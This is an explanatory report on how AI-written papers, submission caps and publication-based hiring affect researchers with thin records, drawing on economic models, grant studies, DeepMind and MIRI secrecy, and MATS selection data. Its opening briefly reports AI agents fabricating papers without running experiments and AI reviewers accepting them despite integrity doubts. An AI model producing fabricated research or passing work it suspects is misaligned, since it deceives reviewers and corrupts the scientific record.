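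AI reviewers don't reliably catch bad papers either. In another test that Liu and colleagues cite, AI agents wrote fabricated papers without running any experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave passing scores.

### Caps on submissions

NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 together received about 65,800 submissions. ICLR received 76,139 reviews, nearly four per paper. Submissions were growing before AI could write papers, so AI accounts for only part of the total.

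Liu and colleagues use a model to show how easily produced papers and careless reviewing could reinforce each other. In the model, authors choose between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work, while reviewers choose between checking carefully and judging quickly by superficial features. If papers designed for acceptance add to the reviewing load, more reviewers will judge quickly, which makes exploratory work less rewarding.

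Suppose exploratory work benefits an author by 1 unit more than safer work when every reviewer is careful, and by 1 unit less when none are. Authors then start switching to safe work once more than half of the reviews are superficial. Reviewers have a similar tipping point. A field that passes both can get stuck, because a lone author who returns to exploratory work gains little, and a lone reviewer who returns to careful checking just has more work. Liu and colleagues offer this as a warning about what could happen, using illustrative numbers.

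Several venues have tried to curb submissions. ICLR 2027 allows 20 per author. STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows five and asks for a video of an author explaining each one. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee (2026) says it adopted these rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. But a cap per author doesn't limit how many people submit, and the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years.

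According to Pal and Park, arXiv, the free website where many researchers post preprints, introduced a quota of two submissions per person per month in October 2026. That still allows 24 preprints a year, so it restrains only the most prolific authors, and an employer looking at a student with four papers learns nothing from it. The STOC video may be more useful to employers because it shows at least one author explaining the work, though giving a rehearsed talk is easier than answering questions.

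### Deep study or the AI shortcut

In Pal and Park's model, deep study and the AI shortcut have different results for different applicants. There are three types:

- High-potential applicants write many papers whether they study their field deeply or take a shortcut with AI.
- Medium-potential applicants write many papers only if they take the shortcut. Deep study leaves them with few.
- Low-potential applicants have few papers and no deep understanding, and they don't get a choice.

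Deep study always produces understanding and the shortcut never does. Deep study also takes more effort, especially for medium-potential applicants.

The recruiter can't see an applicant's type or how they studied. It sees only whether they have many papers or few, and whether they pass a test of understanding, such as an interview. People who understand the field always pass. People who don't understand it fail with a probability that Pal and Park call the test's accuracy. A recruiter who hires someone receives

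payoff = *Ay* + *Bu*

Here *y* is 1 if the applicant has many papers and 0 if they have few, and *u* is 1 if the applicant understands the field and 0 if they don't. *A* is how much the recruiter values the papers, and *B* is how much they value understanding. A recruiter who rejects the applicant gets *r*, the value of their next best option.

Pal and Park then found five equilibria, meaning patterns of study and hiring that no applicant or recruiter would want to abandon on their own. The percentages in the table come from their own example, in which 30% of applicants have high potential, 50% medium and 20% low, and the test catches 90% of people who don't understand.

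| Who studies deeply | Whom the recruiter hires | Share of applicants hired | Share of hires who understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 0% | – |
| High-potential only | Many papers and a pass | 35% | 86% |
| High- and medium-potential | Anyone who passes | 82% | 98% |
| Medium-potential only | Few papers and a pass | 52% | 96% |
| Nobody | Anyone with many papers | 80% | 0% |

The last row applies when papers alone are worth at least as much as the next best option (*A* ≥ *r*). It is then the only equilibrium, because people with many papers get the job even if they fail the test. When *A* < *r*, any of the other four equilibria can arise, depending on the values, and often several are possible.

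### A higher bar for people with few papers

Let *r* = 1 and *A* = 0.4, so that papers are valuable but don't justify hiring someone on their own. First suppose that only high-potential applicants study deeply. Out of 100 applicants, 30 study deeply and pass. Another 50 take the shortcut, and 5 of them pass by luck. So 30 of the 35 applicants with many papers and a pass, or 86%, understand the field. Hiring one of them is worth 0.4 + 0.86*B* on average, which is at least 1 if *B* is at least 0.70.

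Among applicants with few papers, all 50 medium-potential ones pass if they study deeply, along with 2 of the 20 low-potential ones. So 96% of those who pass understand the field. But they bring no papers, so hiring one is worth only 0.96*B*, and the recruiter hires them only if *B* is at least 1.04.

Applicants with few papers face a higher bar, even though those who pass are more likely to understand the field. The bar is higher because the recruiter values the papers they lack, not because there is any reason to doubt them. If *A* were below about 0.11, applicants with few papers would face the lower bar.

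A better test lowers both bars but doesn't close the gap between them. As the accuracy approaches 100%, the bars fall to 0.60 and 1.00, which differ by *A*. A person with a thin record therefore needs employers to care less about papers as well as to test understanding well. Departments have a good reason to care less, because papers that anyone could have produced with AI aren't worth much to them. But the link between publications and university rankings may keep *A* high for some time.

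The higher bar can also change what a thin record means. If *B* is 0.9, then among applicants who pass, the recruiter hires only those with many papers. Medium-potential applicants therefore gain nothing from deep study and take the shortcut. Only low-potential applicants are left with few papers, and any who pass were lucky. Looking back, the recruiter would correctly conclude that it was right to reject this group, even though its own hiring rule had led the able applicants to leave it.

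How much a pass means also depends on who else has few papers. In Pal and Park's example, 98% of hires understand if the employer hires everyone who passes, compared with 86% if it also requires papers. If 60% of applicants had low potential, only 10% medium and 30% high, requiring papers as well would give the better result, 97% compared with 87%.

The model probably overstates the prospects of people with few papers, because its recruiter can hire any number of applicants, while real employers have a fixed number of jobs. If *B* is 1.1 and everyone who can study deeply does, an applicant with many papers and a pass is worth 1.5 to the recruiter, and one with few papers and a pass is worth about 1.06. Both are worth hiring, but if there were only 30 jobs for every 100 applicants, the 30 high-potential applicants would fill them all.

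### The trap in which nobody studies

In the first row of the table, nobody studies deeply and nobody gets hired. This outcome sustains itself, which is why Pal and Park want departments to change together. It can occur whenever papers alone don't justify hiring, however much the recruiter values understanding. An applicant who studies deeply looks exactly like applicants who passed by luck, and is still rejected.

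Pal and Park simulated how recruiters and applicants might learn by copying whoever was doing best. The simulated populations often settled into a state where nobody studied deeply, even when a better outcome was available. This happened more often when the test was inaccurate. When the test caught only half of the people who didn't understand, high-potential applicants rarely studied deeply.

Applicants' beliefs about the test matter as much as how good it is. If they think they can easily bluff through an interview, they will take the shortcut even if they would have been caught. Employers therefore have a reason to publish how they test people and how many fail.

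Recruiters could plausibly stop trusting interviews and go back to choosing people by university or personal contacts. A total collapse in hiring is not realistic, since departments that need teachers will hire someone.

### When many papers count against an applicant

In the fourth row of the table, the recruiter assumes that anyone with many papers used the shortcut, and rejects them even if they pass. High-potential applicants would have many papers however they studied, so they have no reason to study deeply, and the recruiter's assumption turns out to be correct. Medium-potential applicants do study, and having few papers and a pass indicates that an applicant understands. Pal and Park call this "reverse sorting".

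This would be good news for people with thin records, but it depends on the model's odd assumption that able researchers can't choose to publish less or leave papers off a CV. In practice they could do both, especially where the committee asks for only three works.

Pal and Park also consider what happens if AI lets high-potential applicants write far more papers than anyone else could. A recruiter who sees such a long list knows that the applicant took the shortcut. With *A* = 0.4, the list is worth 0.8 to the recruiter, which is still less than 1, so the recruiter rejects the applicant. High-potential applicants then have a strong reason to study deeply. Reverse sorting also disappears for the study costs Pal and Park use, as long as the recruiter makes sensible guesses about unexpected applicants.

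At *A* = 0.6 the huge list is worth 1.2, and the recruiter hires an applicant who has one but doesn't understand the field. In general, able people now stop studying when the recruiter places only half as much value on each paper as was needed before. The recruiter may then hire high-potential applicants for their huge lists and medium-potential ones for their understanding, in which case only 61% of the people it hires understand the field.

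Pal and Park recommend that departments announce in advance that a huge publication list alone won't get anyone a job, even if no applicant has one yet. In their simulations, recruiters who had never seen such a list sometimes drifted into accepting one, because changing a rule they never used did them no harm. When that happened, able applicants stopped studying.

### What the model leaves out

Pal and Park acknowledge that applicants in their model can't learn by working with AI. This assumption is doubtful, since *Performance Manipulation* (2026), another model of hiring, cites growing evidence that AI can help people learn skills faster. On that view, papers and tests permanently stop separating people by ability only if AI improves faster than it helps people learn.

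The trap can break even if only a minority of AI users learn the field. Suppose every high- and medium-potential applicant uses AI, but a fifth of them still come to understand the field. Out of 80 such applicants, 16 understand it and pass, and about 6 of the other 64 pass by luck. Then 71% of the people with many papers and a pass understand the field. With *A* = 0.4, the recruiter should hire them if *B* is at least 0.84. A pass is again evidence of understanding, so high-potential applicants have a reason to study deeply.

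The evidence is mixed. Pal and Park cite a study of competitive programmers in which practising in an AI-like style was associated with weaker skill growth in some groups and stronger performance in others. Someone who spends a week arguing with an AI model about a proof will probably learn more than someone who asks for the proof and submits it, but their papers could look identical.

Understanding can also be partial. A student may know every detail of one experiment and little about the rest of the field, so the result of an interview would depend on the questions. People who understand the work also fail interviews because they are nervous or haven't prepared, and someone with few papers has less to fall back on after a bad interview.

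The model's most important omission for people with thin records is bad luck in research. High-potential applicants in the model always end up with many papers, so it leaves out able people whose ambitious projects failed. Suppose a third of the high-potential applicants who study deeply have few papers because their projects didn't work, while medium-potential applicants take the shortcut. Then 10 out of 12 people with few papers who pass would understand the field, which is about as reliable as the 20 out of 25 in the group with many papers. Yet the recruiter would hire the group with few papers only if *B* were at least 1.2, compared with 0.75 for the group with many.

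### When the supervisor can watch

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* covers the problem at an earlier stage, when research assistants work for a professor in the hope of a strong recommendation and a PhD place. It draws mainly on economics, where many students now do a year or two of this work before applying. A machine learning student in a professor's lab is in a similar position.

The professor in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* can't directly see how hard a research assistant thinks and has to judge this from the work the assistant hands in. AI makes this harder because it lets an assistant produce a polished literature review or tidy code with little thought, which the article calls "effort laundering". This weakens letters of recommendation as well as papers, since a professor who can't tell whether the assistant did the thinking can't write an informative letter.

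Whether a letter separates strong assistants from weak ones depends on Spence's condition. Suppose a good letter is worth 5 to an assistant, and earning it takes effort equivalent to 3 for an able assistant and 8 for a weaker one. Only the able assistant does the work. If AI reduces the effort to 2 and 4, both do the work and get the letter, so it no longer separates them. AI that mainly helps abler assistants would instead make good output more informative. Both outcomes are consistent with the article's argument, which therefore doesn't imply that AI always weakens the signal.

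Professors can protect the value of their recommendation letters by giving assistants work that AI can't easily do and watching how they do it. The article also suggests short oral examinations, checks that results replicate, and disclosure of AI use. These changes could help someone whose project failed, because a professor who watched a student find a subtle reason why an idea couldn't work can describe that work specifically, even without a paper. Professors may still exaggerate to get their own students into good programmes, and only concern for their reputation discourages this.

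Not every student will get that kind of supervision. In the model, professors who want a few excellent papers hire at most one assistant and use AI to help with difficult new ideas. Professors who want many papers tend to automate routine work and hire assistants to manage it. Their assistants may finish with longer publication lists but less practice at coming up with ideas. An admissions committee that wants people who can lead their own research would therefore favour the wrong group if it counted papers.

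### Falling back on experience

In *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (September 2026), Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy, of Stanford and Cornell, ask what employers do when application materials become less reliable. 冷眸 (2026) gives a detailed account of the paper in Chinese in *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？*.

In their model, an employer sees each applicant's work experience and a noisy application, and must decide whom to evaluate properly. It estimates how well someone fits the job by averaging two numbers:

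estimate = *κ* × application + (1 − *κ*) × average for people with the same experience

The weight *κ* is high when applications are reliable. As AI makes them noisier, *κ* falls and the employer relies more on experience. In one hypothetical example, experienced people average 0.5, newcomers average −0.5, and anyone above 0 can do the job. An able newcomer sends an application that looks like 1.5, and a weak but experienced person sends one that looks like −0.5.

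| Applicant | Estimate when *κ* = 0.8 | Estimate when *κ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Able newcomer | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Weak but experienced | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The employer ranks the candidates correctly when their applications are reliable but reverses the order when they aren't. This can happen without any prejudice against newcomers. Of all the groups in the model, able newcomers lose the most as applications get noisier. Able people with experience lose less, and people who can't do the job may gain because their weak applications count less against them.

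In research hiring, the "experience" could be a well-known university, a previous job at a leading lab, or papers from before AI could write them. All three are out of reach for someone who is starting now or whose earlier project failed. Getting a paper accepted used to help such people prove themselves. If employers trust new papers less and use nothing else in their place, prestige will matter more.

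The employer in this model also evaluates too few people, because it ignores what a job is worth to the applicant. If a full evaluation costs 1 and a good hire is worth 4 to the employer, it evaluates only people with at least a 25% chance of being good. If the job is also worth 4 to the person who gets it, evaluating anyone with at least a 12.5% chance would be worthwhile for the employer and applicant together.

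A cheap first test can help. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of being good, so the employer would normally reject them, and a short work sample is passed by 80% of good applicants and 20% of the others. Passing raises the applicant's chance of being good to 50%, above the employer's 25% bar. The employer then benefits from testing as long as it costs less than 0.32 per applicant.

In the model, AI makes it more expensive to identify good people. That assumption may be wrong, because employers can use AI too, for example to run first interviews with every applicant. AI may also make some applications more informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a 2026 study of hiring and start-up investment, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright find that applicants' use of AI can either increase or reduce evaluators' mistakes.

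Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, reach a similar conclusion about experience with a different argument. In their model, applicants deliberately inflate cover letters and take-home assignments, and some are much better at this than others. As these differences grow, strong materials increasingly reflect skill at inflating them rather than ability. The hiring rule that is best for employers and applicants together then approaches one based on credentials and work history alone. The result assumes that, among people with the same credentials, skill at using AI to polish an application is unrelated to ability at the job. That is reasonable for surgeons, Qian and Yu's example, but less so for machine learning researchers, who use AI tools in their daily work.

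Employers may also keep asking for long take-home assignments after they stop affecting who gets hired, because the burden falls on applicants. Qian and Yu construct an extreme case in which the effort offsets nearly all of the job's value to the people hired.

They propose two tracks. An employer would hire people with very strong credentials without asking them for anything more, and offer some of the others an optional way in through harder assignments. Only people who are both able and very good at presenting their work would find the second track worth trying. It captures nearly all the benefit that such assignments can still provide. But the number of jobs it fills roughly halves each time differences in AI skill double, so most people with thin records would still not get in.

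## What does a thin record cost a researcher whose project failed or stayed private?

A researcher without a paper is hurt mostly because evaluators don't know what they attempted. The failure may be weak evidence about ability, but evaluators can't accept every excuse, because someone who hardly worked can offer the same one. The best evidence on how a setback affects a career comes from American biomedicine, where young scientists who narrowly missed a grant were more likely to leave, but those who stayed later wrote more influential papers than the winners. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of machine learning researchers whose projects failed.

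### What a missing paper says about ability

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of all researchers are strong and half are weak. A safe project, such as testing a known method on new data, produces a paper 90% of the time for a strong researcher and 50% of the time for a weak one. A long-shot project, which is unlikely to succeed but would have a large result if it did, produces a paper 20% of the time for a strong researcher and 2% of the time for a weak one.

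An evaluator sees a researcher with no paper and assumes the project was safe. With safe projects, 10 out of 100 strong researchers and 50 out of 100 weak ones end up without a paper, so the chance that this researcher is strong is 10 in 60, or 17%. If the evaluator knows that the project was a long shot, the numbers without a paper are 80 out of 100 strong researchers and 98 out of 100 weak ones, so the chance is 80 in 178, or 45%.

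The evaluator would have said 50% before seeing any results. Failing at a long shot lowers that by only 5 points, to 45%, and the wrong assumption about the project lowers it by another 28, to 17%. An evaluator who doesn't know what the project was, but knows that some people take long shots, ends up between 17% and 45%.

| What the evaluator believes about the project | Chance that the researcher is strong |
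|---|---|
| It was safe | 17% |
| One researcher in five takes long shots | 29% |
| Three in ten strong researchers take long shots, and one in ten weak ones | 36% |
| It was a long shot | 45% |
| Nobody could have published it, whatever it found | 50% |

The last row describes confidential work, but an evaluator who doesn't know about the confidentiality may still say 17%.

Repeated failures widen the gap between the chance that a researcher is strong and an evaluator's estimate of that chance. After three risky projects without a paper, the chance is still 35%, but an evaluator who mistakes all three for safe projects puts it below 1%.

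A paper from a long shot raises the chance that the researcher is strong to 91%, compared with 64% for a paper from a safe project, but a publication count gives both the same credit. Researchers who take long shots are penalized in full when they fail and get no extra credit when they succeed. A strong researcher who wants a paper by graduation is therefore better off choosing the safe project.

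The results depend on how much ability matters in long-shot work. If strong researchers succeeded at long shots 60% of the time instead of 20%, a failure would be real evidence against a researcher, and even a fully informed evaluator would put the chance that the researcher is strong at 29%.

### Why evaluators can't simply excuse failure

An applicant can tell the evaluator that the project was a long shot, but so can someone whose easy project failed or who did very little in the three years. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use a mathematical model to show why this is hard to fix. In the model, a scientific community rewards its members with jobs, money and prestige, but it sees only their results, not how hard they worked or how risky their projects were.

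In their numerical example, *r* is the chance that a project yields nothing publishable even if the researcher works as hard as possible. Riskier projects produce better papers when they work, so a publishable result is worth *r* on average. A hard-working researcher's average output is then

output = *r* × (1 − *r*)

This is highest at *r* = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. Full effort costs the researcher 0.1. A reward is worth its square root to the person who gets it, so researchers dislike gambling with their livelihoods. With these numbers, the community could try several ways of rewarding people:

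1. It pays everyone 0.25, whatever they produce. That is worth 0.5 to a researcher, who keeps 0.4 after working hard or the full 0.5 after doing nothing. Nobody works.
2. It pays only people who publish, and pays the same for every paper. Everyone now works hard, but they all choose *r* = 0, because a project with no risk is certain to give them a paper. In this example, such papers are worth nothing.
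3. It pays exactly what each paper is worth. Researchers now take some risk, but they stop at *r* = 1/3 because they fear ending up with nothing. Average output is 0.22.
4. It pays even more for the best papers and less for ordinary ones. This can push researchers to *r* = 1/2 and output to 0.25, but it leaves them worse off because so much of their income depends on luck.

The second scheme is a publication count. It gets people to work and gives them no reason to take risks.

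Gross and Bergstrom then ask which scheme researchers would choose, since academics largely set their own rules for hiring and promotion. Researchers would choose a scheme that spreads rewards more evenly than the fourth, and under it they would take less risk and put in somewhat less effort. Output falls to about 0.203, or 19% below the maximum. Evaluators who penalise a missing paper may therefore be following a rule that most researchers prefer, even though it slows science.

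If the community could see effort, the problem would disappear even if risk stayed hidden, because the community could reward everyone who worked hard equally and treat a failed project as bad luck. Someone with a failed project therefore needs to convince an employer that they worked hard and well, and also explain that the idea was ambitious. A supervisor usually knows how hard and how well they worked, but Gross and Bergstrom point out that academic supervisors mostly reward people according to what the wider field thinks of their papers. A manager at a company has more freedom to reward a good attempt.

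The model treats all researchers as equally able and gives each one project. Real researchers can run a safe project alongside a risky one, and a skilled researcher can often rescue something useful from a failure. The proof also covers only the case where effort changes the chance of a publishable result but not its quality. A second numerical example, where effort changes both, showed the same pattern, but Gross and Bergstrom couldn't prove it in general.

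They see some promise in journals that accept null results and in Registered Reports, where reviewers approve a study's design before anyone knows the outcome. They expect both to help surveys, clinical trials and replications more than mathematical or theoretical work. An alignment researcher who spends a year finding out that a definition is incoherent would probably gain little from either.

Risky work can also become rarer without anyone responding to incentives. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates labs that compete over many generations. In the simulation, risk-taking is more likely to survive when successful risky projects earn much larger rewards. If funders avoid risky projects and journals rarely take them, the labs that do them collect fewer successes and gradually disappear. A student who learns to choose projects in a surviving lab will probably learn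 to choose safe ones.

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) examines published research in biomedicine and chemistry. It finds that scientists pass up most opportunities for high-risk work, though they take more risk than they would if they cared only about citations. Prize winners and highly cited papers use rare, risky strategies more often than others do. That doesn't show that taking risks helps scientists on average, because those who took the same risks and failed don't win prizes.

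### Narrowly missing a grant

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) measures what a setback does to a career by looking for people who were equally good before it happened. It uses applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The sample is scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years and whose proposals, submitted between 1990 and 2005, scored very close to the funding cutoff. Of these, 561 won a grant and 623 missed one. The two groups had similar publication records, citations and institutions beforehand. The winners then received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

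The near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years by an estimated 12.6 percentage points. Some of the people who left may have continued their research with other funders or in industry. Still, they had spent years in training and had written a proposal that was almost funded.

The people who stayed published about as many papers as the winners, despite having less money at first. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. This advantage continued in the next five years.

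One explanation is that the less able or less determined left after the setback, so those who remained were better from the start. To test this, Wang, Jones and Wang removed winners until both groups had lost the same share of people, choosing those with many papers but few highly cited ones. The near-miss group was still ahead. They also checked whether its members had moved to more novel topics, found better collaborators or changed institutions, but none of these explained the gap. Some in the near-miss group may have worked harder or learned from the rejection.

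A rough calculation suggests that the field as a whole lost little. Suppose 88 people in the near-miss group stayed for every 100 winners who did, and everyone who stayed published equally often. For every 1,000 papers by winners, the near-miss group would write 880. About 133 of the winners' papers would be highly cited, compared with about 142 of the near-miss group's. Almost all the loss would fall on the dozen who left.

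The study gives employers a reason not to hold an old near miss against someone who is still doing research, but it is less informative about a student with no papers. Everyone in the study had got far enough to apply for a major grant, and they mostly lost money, whereas someone whose three-year project failed has lost three years of work. The closest evidence in machine learning is a study which found that researchers were less likely to get a job at a large technology company after ICLR rejected their paper, but it didn't measure whether they later wrote better papers.

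### Unusual work that succeeds late

Even a risky project that succeeds may not help a researcher in time. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied about 660,000 papers from 2001 in all scientific fields. They called a paper novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations from distant fields. They found a new combination in 11% of papers, and called the top 1% in each field by this measure "highly novel".

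After 15 years, a highly novel paper had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in its field than a comparable ordinary paper. Its odds of being in the least cited tenth were also 15% higher. The true risk is probably greater, because the data include only published papers.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers gained recognition slowly. When they counted citations over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. They became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a clear advantage. One of the study's examples is a 2004 paper on a method for automatically slicing and imaging brain tissue, which later helped researchers who map the brain. The paper didn't reach the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

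A student's best paper may be only two years old when they apply for jobs, so if it is highly novel, many of its citations may not have arrived yet. The journal's name doesn't make up for the missing citations, because highly novel papers appeared in journals with an Impact Factor (roughly, the average number of recent citations per article) about 17% lower than that of the journals that published comparable papers.

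Highly novel papers owed their success to citations from other fields. In their own field, they were less likely to be among the most cited for the first seven years and had no clear advantage after that. This also tends to limit their value in hiring, because a hiring committee usually consists of people from the applicant's own field.

Journals may also take longer to accept novel work. Information Matters' *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (2022) reports on a study of about 700,000 publications in which more novel manuscripts took longer from submission to acceptance. Machine learning conferences decide on a fixed date, so reviewers who are unsure about an unusual paper can't take a few extra months. They are more likely to reject it, and the authors then have to wait for the next deadline.

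None of these figures come from machine learning alone. Papers in that field collect citations faster, so the waiting times are probably shorter, and an Impact Factor matters less than the name of a conference. But the bias may well be in the same direction, since rejected ICLR papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be among the most disruptive.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

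Some researchers have good results but can't show them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company holds back "strategic" generative AI papers for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing.

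A six-month embargo is a substantial delay for someone planning to change jobs. NeurIPS then takes four and a half months to decide on a paper. A researcher who submits as soon as the embargo ends and gets in on the first try can list the acceptance ten and a half months after finishing the work. A rejection or a badly timed deadline extends the wait to well over a year.

The rules may also affect some results more than others. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If the claims are true, a safety researcher who finds a serious flaw in a Google model could publish less that year than a colleague who finds none.

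DeepMind's researchers can still find other jobs. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) cites figures from Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent, showing that DeepMind used to add about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left and now adds about two. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers noted that the change coincided with the tighter publication rules and suggested that they had made DeepMind less attractive, but higher pay elsewhere could explain the moves just as well.

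These figures don't show how many of the leavers had recent papers, or how many people applied elsewhere and got no offers. But a few years of confidential work at DeepMind are probably much less damaging than a few years without papers elsewhere. Rival employers know that DeepMind hires selectively and kept paying this person, and they often employ former colleagues who can vouch for them. A newcomer at a small organisation has less of this evidence to offer.

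### Private research at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small alignment nonprofit in Berkeley, went much further than DeepMind. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

Soares gave several reasons for keeping MIRI's research private. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what an aligned AI system would be, and its ideas were still too rough to help outsiders much. Explaining them took time away from research. Some of the ideas might also help other people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Researchers who worried about this while working in public avoided whole lines of thought, and reported thinking more freely in private.

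Soares expected substantial drawbacks for MIRI, which would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, raise money and get feedback from outsiders. His list leaves out what would happen to researchers who later needed another job. That omission matters because MIRI didn't require a PhD, a machine learning background or any research experience, so someone could join without a record and still have none when they left.

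Soares also complained that no AI venue was suited to the kind of progress MIRI was making. A researcher might become slightly less confused about a concept, but the conclusion usually sounds obvious once stated. Conceptual researchers have this problem even if they are free to publish.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful, partly because others could learn from its consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). The policy was also only a default. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a researcher about to join after an internship at OpenAI planned to keep writing publicly.

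In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023) discuss a team of junior researchers who worked at MIRI from September 2022 under loose supervision from Soares. Kwa says that for a year the team usually picked up a problem, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it after a few days to a few months. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with the output.

The team could share its own ideas but needed approval to share anything from Soares. Because the point was to learn how Soares thought, the members often couldn't tell which ideas were his. They were reluctant to share anything, since doing so would have meant a long conversation about where each insight came from. When they finally discussed their work with an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Because of the secrecy, Kwa also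 lost time he could have spent on a better project.

Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, disagreed with much of this. Gillen found the secrecy rules reasonable and had learned more in those months than at any other time, although the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett was disappointed with the results but felt much better at thinking about alignment than a year before. If they are right, they became better researchers in ways their publication lists would not show.

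Kwa's later plans show how hard it is to avoid the usual signals. Kwa was looking for collaborators with some experience, such as a PhD related to computer science or two papers at top machine learning conferences. After talking to dozens of people at ICML, Kwa also guessed that the average author there would drop a problem as hard as MIRI's and do something that would yield a paper, which is what Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts.

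MIRI later closed its team for agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would behave. After a little over a month out of work, Abram Demski, an experienced member of that team, asked readers of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* to fund the research directly. Secretive work had left Demski with a "somewhat burned-out feeling". Demski thought the work had gone more slowly because it lacked the feedback that public research gets, and planned to write more openly and perhaps publish academic papers.

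Demski did have years of public writing to point to. One reader who signed up to donate said it had taught them a lot and affected their own research. Donors could judge the public work but would have had to take the rest on trust.

These accounts come from a few people who chose to speak. Their projects were not only private but also conceptual and mostly unsuccessful, so the accounts can't show how much of the harm to their careers came from secrecy.

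### Visas

Researchers who want to work abroad may also need publications to qualify for a visa. The United States offers the O-1A visa to people with "extraordinary ability" in science, among other fields. Under federal regulations, someone without a major international prize normally needs at least three of eight kinds of evidence. These include authorship of scholarly articles and original contributions of major significance. In its guidance, US Citizenship and Immigration Services accepts a high level of citations as evidence of such contributions.

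A researcher can qualify without papers. The other six kinds of evidence are smaller prizes, membership of selective associations, press coverage of their work, judging other people's work, a critical role at a distinguished organisation, and high pay. A senior DeepMind researcher whose recent work is all confidential might qualify through pay, an important role and reviewing for conferences. Someone who spent the same years working alone on a small grant, on an idea that failed, might have none of the eight.

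## How do alignment fellowships select, and what do publications predict there?

MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two of the best-known alignment fellowships, don't require applicants to have published. Papers probably help people get into MATS, because most mentors see only applications selected by an automated score based partly on publications. But MATS's data suggest that applications poorly predict how mentors will rate a fellow's work, and that a good publication record mainly predicts more publications.

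### Where the MATS data come from

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, runs for about 12 weeks. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about three quarters of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months.

An analysis of MATS's selection process, dated 10 May 2026, appeared on an unbranded website with no named author. It is very probably by MATS (2026), because it uses applications and private mentor evaluations that only MATS is likely to hold. It also mentions a colleague called Sanyu, and a staff page, MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, describes him as running the application process. The analysis gives the same size for the summer 2026 programme as MATS's *Summer 2026*, about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

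The notes mention CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's programming tool, so an AI system probably did some of the work. The written conclusions don't always match the tables. According to the text, for example, applications explain less than 25% of the variation in mentor scores, but the table gives 34% and 26% for two of the three cohorts. It is safer to rely on the tables, though nobody outside MATS appears to have checked them.

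### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS's tenth cohort, in summer 2026, was the first with a central review. Before that, mentors reviewed most applications themselves. *Apply to MATS 8.0* said mentors would judge applicants mainly on their relevant research experience and their answers to the mentors' questions.

In the new process, applicants described their background and motivation and picked one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model then removed the roughly 10% who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

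Next, a language model scored the remaining applications against written criteria, labelling each of an applicant's skills as familiar, applied or expert. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* defines "expert" as substantial experience with deep evidence, and gives publications and leadership as examples. People whose work is confidential could find such evidence hard to provide.

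Applicants who scored well enough chose research "streams", each led by one or more mentors. Mentors could interview applicants or set a work test, then ranked the ones they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the totals.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the automated screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36% |
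| Got an interview, work test or other interest from a stream | 519 | 24% |
| Made at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 9% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 6% |

The scoring step removed 1,187 people, more than any other step. As in a faculty search, most rejections came before anyone had talked to the applicant about their research. Most rejected applicants also never had a mentor read their application.

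About 5% of applicants who picked the theory track got an offer, compared with 6% for the empirical track, though many picked both.

### Two applicants and one score

For the empirical track, MATS combined each applicant's scores into a single number between 0 and 4, which it calls the composite:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

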